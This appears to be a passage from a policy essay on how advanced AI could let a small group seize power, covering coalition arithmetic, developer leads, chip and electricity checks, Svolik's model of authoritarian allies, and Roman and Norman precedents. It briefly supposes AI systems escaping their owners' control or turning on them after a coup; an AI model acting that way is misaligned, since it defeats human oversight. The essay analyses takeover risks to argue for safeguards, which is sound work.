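Expectations explain only part of why coups succeed or fail. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though all the top officers supported it, and the Turkish plotters of 2016 failed even though they had taken over several news organisations. Rabinowitz also doubts Singh's reading of a 1967 attempt in Ghana, which ended when loyal officers arrested the plotters. Many of Singh's detailed cases come from Ghana, and Anderson (2016) cautions in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* that countries where coups are normal need a different analysis from those where a coup breaks with all legitimacy.

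Rich democracies belong to the second group. Davidson thinks an elected leader who gradually disables the courts and the legislature, as happened in Venezuela, is a more realistic danger there than a general. Such a leader needs thousands of officials to go along with him. Holding power takes cooperation too. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society had stopped cooperating.

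### How AI could shrink the number

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could make most of these people unnecessary. AI systems that replaced soldiers, officials and workers could be loyal to one person. A few people might also have sole use of the most capable systems, which would give them better advice and technology than anyone trying to stop them.

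The size of the minimum coalition matters so much because each extra person could make the plan fail. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has a 90 percent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 38,000. With 20 people it is 12 percent, and with three it is 73 percent. Real people watch what others do, so the odds for a large group are somewhat better than this, but any member can also reveal the plot.

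Forethought names heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize power. Most billionaires don't belong to any of these groups. Someone with $50 billion in shops and office blocks can pay for a political campaign but has no special access to advanced AI. A person who can use AI to rule without the public's support may not need that billionaire's support either.

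The argument has demanding conditions. AI has to surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and some scenarios also require governments to have handed over much of their work to AI, including fighting. Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to obey their bosses blindly by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. But it worries that leaders will push for blind obedience, or that a war will rush the decision. The systems also have to do what their owner wants. If they don't, he could lose control gradually without any plot, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, or his AI could turn on him after the coup.

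### When does a short lead become a large one?

Rival companies with equally good AI could keep one another in check, so whether a few people could act alone depends largely on how far ahead the leading company is. Forethought argues that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI systems do the work of improving AI.

METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. As a rough estimate, it would double every 11 days if AI research progressed ten times faster.

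| Leader's head start | Ratio of time horizons at today's pace | Ratio if progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 | 7 |
| Three months | 1.8 | About 320 |
| Six months | 3.2 | About 100,000 |

These are ratios of task length, and nobody knows how they would translate into political or military power. The right-hand column also assumes that the follower reaches the faster pace with the same delay as everything else, but it could get there sooner by hiring the leader's staff or stealing its methods. If the leader ran short of chips or ideas and slowed down, the follower would need only a few months to catch up. So the danger is greatest if the leader can do something irreversible in the weeks when it is furthest ahead.

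A government could create a much longer lead by merging the companies into a single national project, which Forethought thinks could be years ahead of anyone else. Rising costs also tend to reduce the number of developers, because a developer has to spend heavily to train a model but little to serve each extra customer.

### How close are the leading developers?

No company had a large lead in late 2026 among models that outsiders can use. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models on coding, science and office work, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next day Google's new model scored 59, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later Anthropic regained first place with another model and OpenAI was second, according to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*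 (2026).

A company can also catch up quickly. After more than seven months without a new model in its top class, Google gained 23 points in one release and drew level with OpenAI (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The leader also depends on the subject. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI leads Anthropic 166 to 164 overall but trails it 164 to 167 on software.

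Models that anyone can download and run are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best of them was where the public frontier had been 93 days earlier. The best American one was 177 days behind. A 93-day gap is modest at today's pace of progress. The three-month row in the table shows roughly what it would amount to if AI began to improve itself.

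These comparisons leave out unreleased models, which matter most. Companies use their best systems internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought noted in 2025 that they didn't have to tell the public what those systems could do. Two companies with equally capable public models could be half a year apart in private. The close race is good evidence that rivals can copy one another's progress at the pace of human research, but weaker evidence about what would happen once progress became faster than that.

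Foreign policy experts are divided on how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46 percent of those they surveyed expect this ability to stay with a few actors until 2035, while 54 percent expect it to spread to dozens.

### States, chips and electricity

AI companies have no armies. A government can arrest a chief executive, occupy a data centre or cut off its power, and it can act on suspicion, long before a company could defend itself. In the same survey, 75 percent of the experts expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states by 2035. But leverage can mean no more than attending a summit, and the heads of several AI companies already did that in June 2026, when they joined the leaders of the Group of Seven rich democracies.

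On Forethought's list, a head of state is more worrying than a company. State power is a strong defence against a rogue company, but it wouldn't stop a rogue president, because he already commands the army. He might not need the lead in AI if he could order the leading company to work for him.

The companies also depend on other firms for chips and electricity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Anthropic's figure is about 11 times its yearly revenue at the current rate, so it can't meet those commitments without years of growth or a lot of outside funding. Most of the world's advanced chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which buys its most important machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Any of these suppliers, or the governments with authority over them, could stop a company that seemed to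 be preparing to seize power.

The suppliers' veto is a good check on a company that tries to dominate over several years, but a poor one on a sudden move. Refusing to sell new chips does little for the first few months, because the chips already in the data centres keep working. Cutting the electricity works at once, but somebody has to realise in time that it is necessary. Suppliers also have a lot to lose by offending their biggest customers.

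A company with a long lead in AI could become powerful without a coup. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects that dominant AI companies could harm firms they disliked by denying them software that every business needed. A bank that lost its AI systems overnight would be like a factory whose workers had all walked out. Carvalho adds that this power depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up. At present, a bank could switch to another supplier or download a three-month-old model.

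### What allies can do about a ruler

If a small group did take power, what would happen to rich people outside it, or to the allies who helped? *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, by the political scientist Milan Svolik, starts from the fact that a dictatorship has no independent court to make the ruler keep his promises. Only his allies' threat to replace him deters him from taking their share of power.

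Insiders have often carried out their threat to remove authoritarian leaders. Svolik counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and whose manner of exit is clear. Insiders removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise.

Boix and Svolik (2009) model this in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*. An ally who stays loyal gets *b* from the ruler if the ruler survives and nothing if the ruler falls. An ally who joins a challenger gets *θ*, but suffers a punishment *r* if the revolt fails. The revolt succeeds if more than a share *m* of the allies join. Each ally has slightly different information about the challenger's offer, so none can be sure what the others will do.

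An ally who is exactly undecided has no idea how many others will join, and so treats every share from none to all as equally likely. He therefore thinks the revolt will fail with probability *m*. Staying loyal is worth *mb* to him and joining is worth *θ* − *mr*, so he joins if

*θ* > *m*(*b* + *r*)

If the ruler has stopped paying an ally, *b* is zero and the ally joins the challenger if *θ* > *mr*. The deal holds when the challenger's offer is too small to attract allies the ruler still pays but large enough to attract those he has stopped paying.

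With invented numbers, let the ruler pay each ally 10, let the punishment be 20, and let a challenger offer 8:

| Share of allies a revolt needs | Offer that tempts paid allies | Offer that tempts cheated allies | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 6 | 4 | Allies revolt even if he pays them |
| 30 percent | 9 | 6 | Allies revolt only if he cheats, so he keeps paying |
| 50 percent | 15 | 10 | Allies stay loyal even if he cheats, so he stops paying |

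In this example the ruler can stop paying his allies once a revolt needs more than 40 percent of them. AI could raise the share a revolt needs above 40 percent by doing work the allies used to do, so that losing a few of them no longer hurt him. AI surveillance could instead lower that threshold by making punishment more severe or more certain. With a punishment of 30 instead of 20, he could stop paying even when a revolt needed only 30 percent of the allies.

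Svolik calls a ruler a contested autocrat if his allies can still threaten him, and an established autocrat if they no longer can. Established autocrats are rare because a ruler usually needs several grabs for power to become one, and his allies can revolt at each. Stalin began as first among equals and needed years to become one. An AI system that improved very fast could make a ruler an established autocrat in one step, before his allies understood that they were losing the power to threaten him, which is their only protection.

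Written rules wouldn't protect the rest of the rich. Most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one party, and Boix and Svolik argue that such bodies make deals last longer by letting allies see what the ruler is doing. But these bodies work only while a revolt is a believable threat, and rulers abandon them when power shifts far enough in their favour. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) similarly hold that a deal to share power needs a way to enforce it as well as a division of the spoils.

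A weak public could leave the rest of the rich worse off. *The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma* (2020) argues that a strong threat from the masses can make it safe for a ruler to share power with elites who fear popular rule even more than he does, as Malaysian businessmen feared communism. If machines ended the threat of revolt, he would have less reason to trust such elites with power and less need of them. Rich people who helped disarm the displaced population could therefore remove the main reason for anyone to share power with them.

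### Would the winners dispossess the other rich?

The history of Rome's senators suggests that an upper class can defeat the people below it and still lose power. Senators built up huge estates worked by slaves, and many free smallholders who couldn't compete became their debtors or tenants. From around 300 CE, emperors tied much of the rural workforce to the land by law. But by the eighth century, senators were no longer the ruling class anywhere in the former western empire. They had relied on soldiers they didn't command, and the new aristocracies grew largely out of armies and the Church.

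If AI owners are like the senators, whoever controls the AI is like the soldiers. A group that won the AI race would have reason to shut down its competitors' AI projects. It might also seize other large fortunes, because in an unsettled regime anyone with money and connections is a possible rival. After winning a civil war in 82 BCE, the Roman general Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and he confiscated their property. According to the historian Appian, the first lists named about 40 senators and 1,600 members of the wealthy class below them.

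The decline of the Roman senators is a poor guide to the future. It took centuries, and families that bought land under Augustus could stay rich for many generations. The senators fell mainly because of invasions and civil wars, not because of their hold over the peasants. Their example could reasonably encourage someone deciding whether to get rich before AI arrives.

Sulla is a better comparison for speed, but he attacked particular rich people and left the rich as a class in place. He roughly doubled the size of the Senate and gave it more power. Some of his supporters, such as Crassus, became enormously rich by buying the victims' property. The Norman Conquest went further. Within 20 years of 1066, William I and his followers had taken nearly all the land held by English lords. William then redistributed much of it because he needed knights to hold the country.

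In each of these cases the winners needed other people. Sulla needed senators to govern, William needed knights, and the Germanic kings who took over Italy and Gaul employed educated Romans as officials and bishops. Many of the old rich survived by being useful. A ruler with reliable AI soldiers and administrators wouldn't need them, so the Roman analogy may overstate their chances of survival.

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a coup. It argues that a state at war would take the AI companies from their owners. Governments have usually hesitated to seize businesses because owners and managers stop investing and working hard if they expect to lose the results. AI systems would keep working as before, so the state would lose little by confiscating them. The owners would have only legal documents, which depend on the state for enforcement.

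This argument is convincing about the owners' lack of force, but less convincing about the state, because it assumes that everyone in government has the same purpose. Ministers, judges and generals own shares too, and lawmakers can expect that powers they use against a billionaire may later be used against them. Confiscation by a working democracy could also be good for the displaced, since voters could demand a share of what the government had taken, but it would be disastrous for them if the people who ordered it no longer had to win elections. After 2000, Russia's oligarchs lost their political influence to the state, and ordinary Russians gained no control over the oligarchs or the state.

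### Does this give the rich a reason to support checks on power?

Forethought thinks that even very powerful people should want strong safeguards while they don't know who would win without them. Suppose 100 people have $10 billion each, and without safeguards one of them will end up with the whole $1 trillion. If their chances are equal, each person's expected wealth is $10 billion either way, but without safeguards each has a 99 percent chance of losing everything.

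The head of the leading AI company faces a different choice. If he has a 40 percent chance of winning, he can expect $400 billion on average without safeguards. Support for safeguards would therefore have to come mainly from the many rich people who have no realistic chance of winning.

They have much more at stake than with a wealth tax, because they could lose their whole fortunes. Cutting that risk by one percentage point is worth as much to them as cutting the chance of a 5 percent tax by 20 points. A few large donors could cover most of the cost, as they did in California.

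So far, the rest of the rich haven't acted as if they were worried about a few people seizing power with AI. The largest donors against California's wealth tax don't appear among the main funders of groups that wanted stricter AI rules. The tax is on the November ballot, so it is a more definite threat to them than a coup, which may never happen. Many rich people also own shares in the companies that safeguards would restrain, and some may expect to be friends with whoever wins.

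Forethought recommends safeguards such as training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders audit them, and having governments buy military AI from several suppliers. It also wants a rule that no single person can direct enough military AI to seize power. These safeguards would not raise taxes. They would protect people displaced by AI mainly by keeping elections going, so that those people could still vote for taxes later.

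That could make some of the rich prefer a narrower arrangement, in which the largest owners jointly supervise the most powerful systems and the public has no say. Svolik's work suggests they should be wary of this, because such a council would be a contested autocracy, in which each member would be safe only as long as the others could still remove whoever was becoming too strong. Courts and voters would also threaten a would-be ruler, and that threat wouldn't depend on a few rivals continuing to trust each other.
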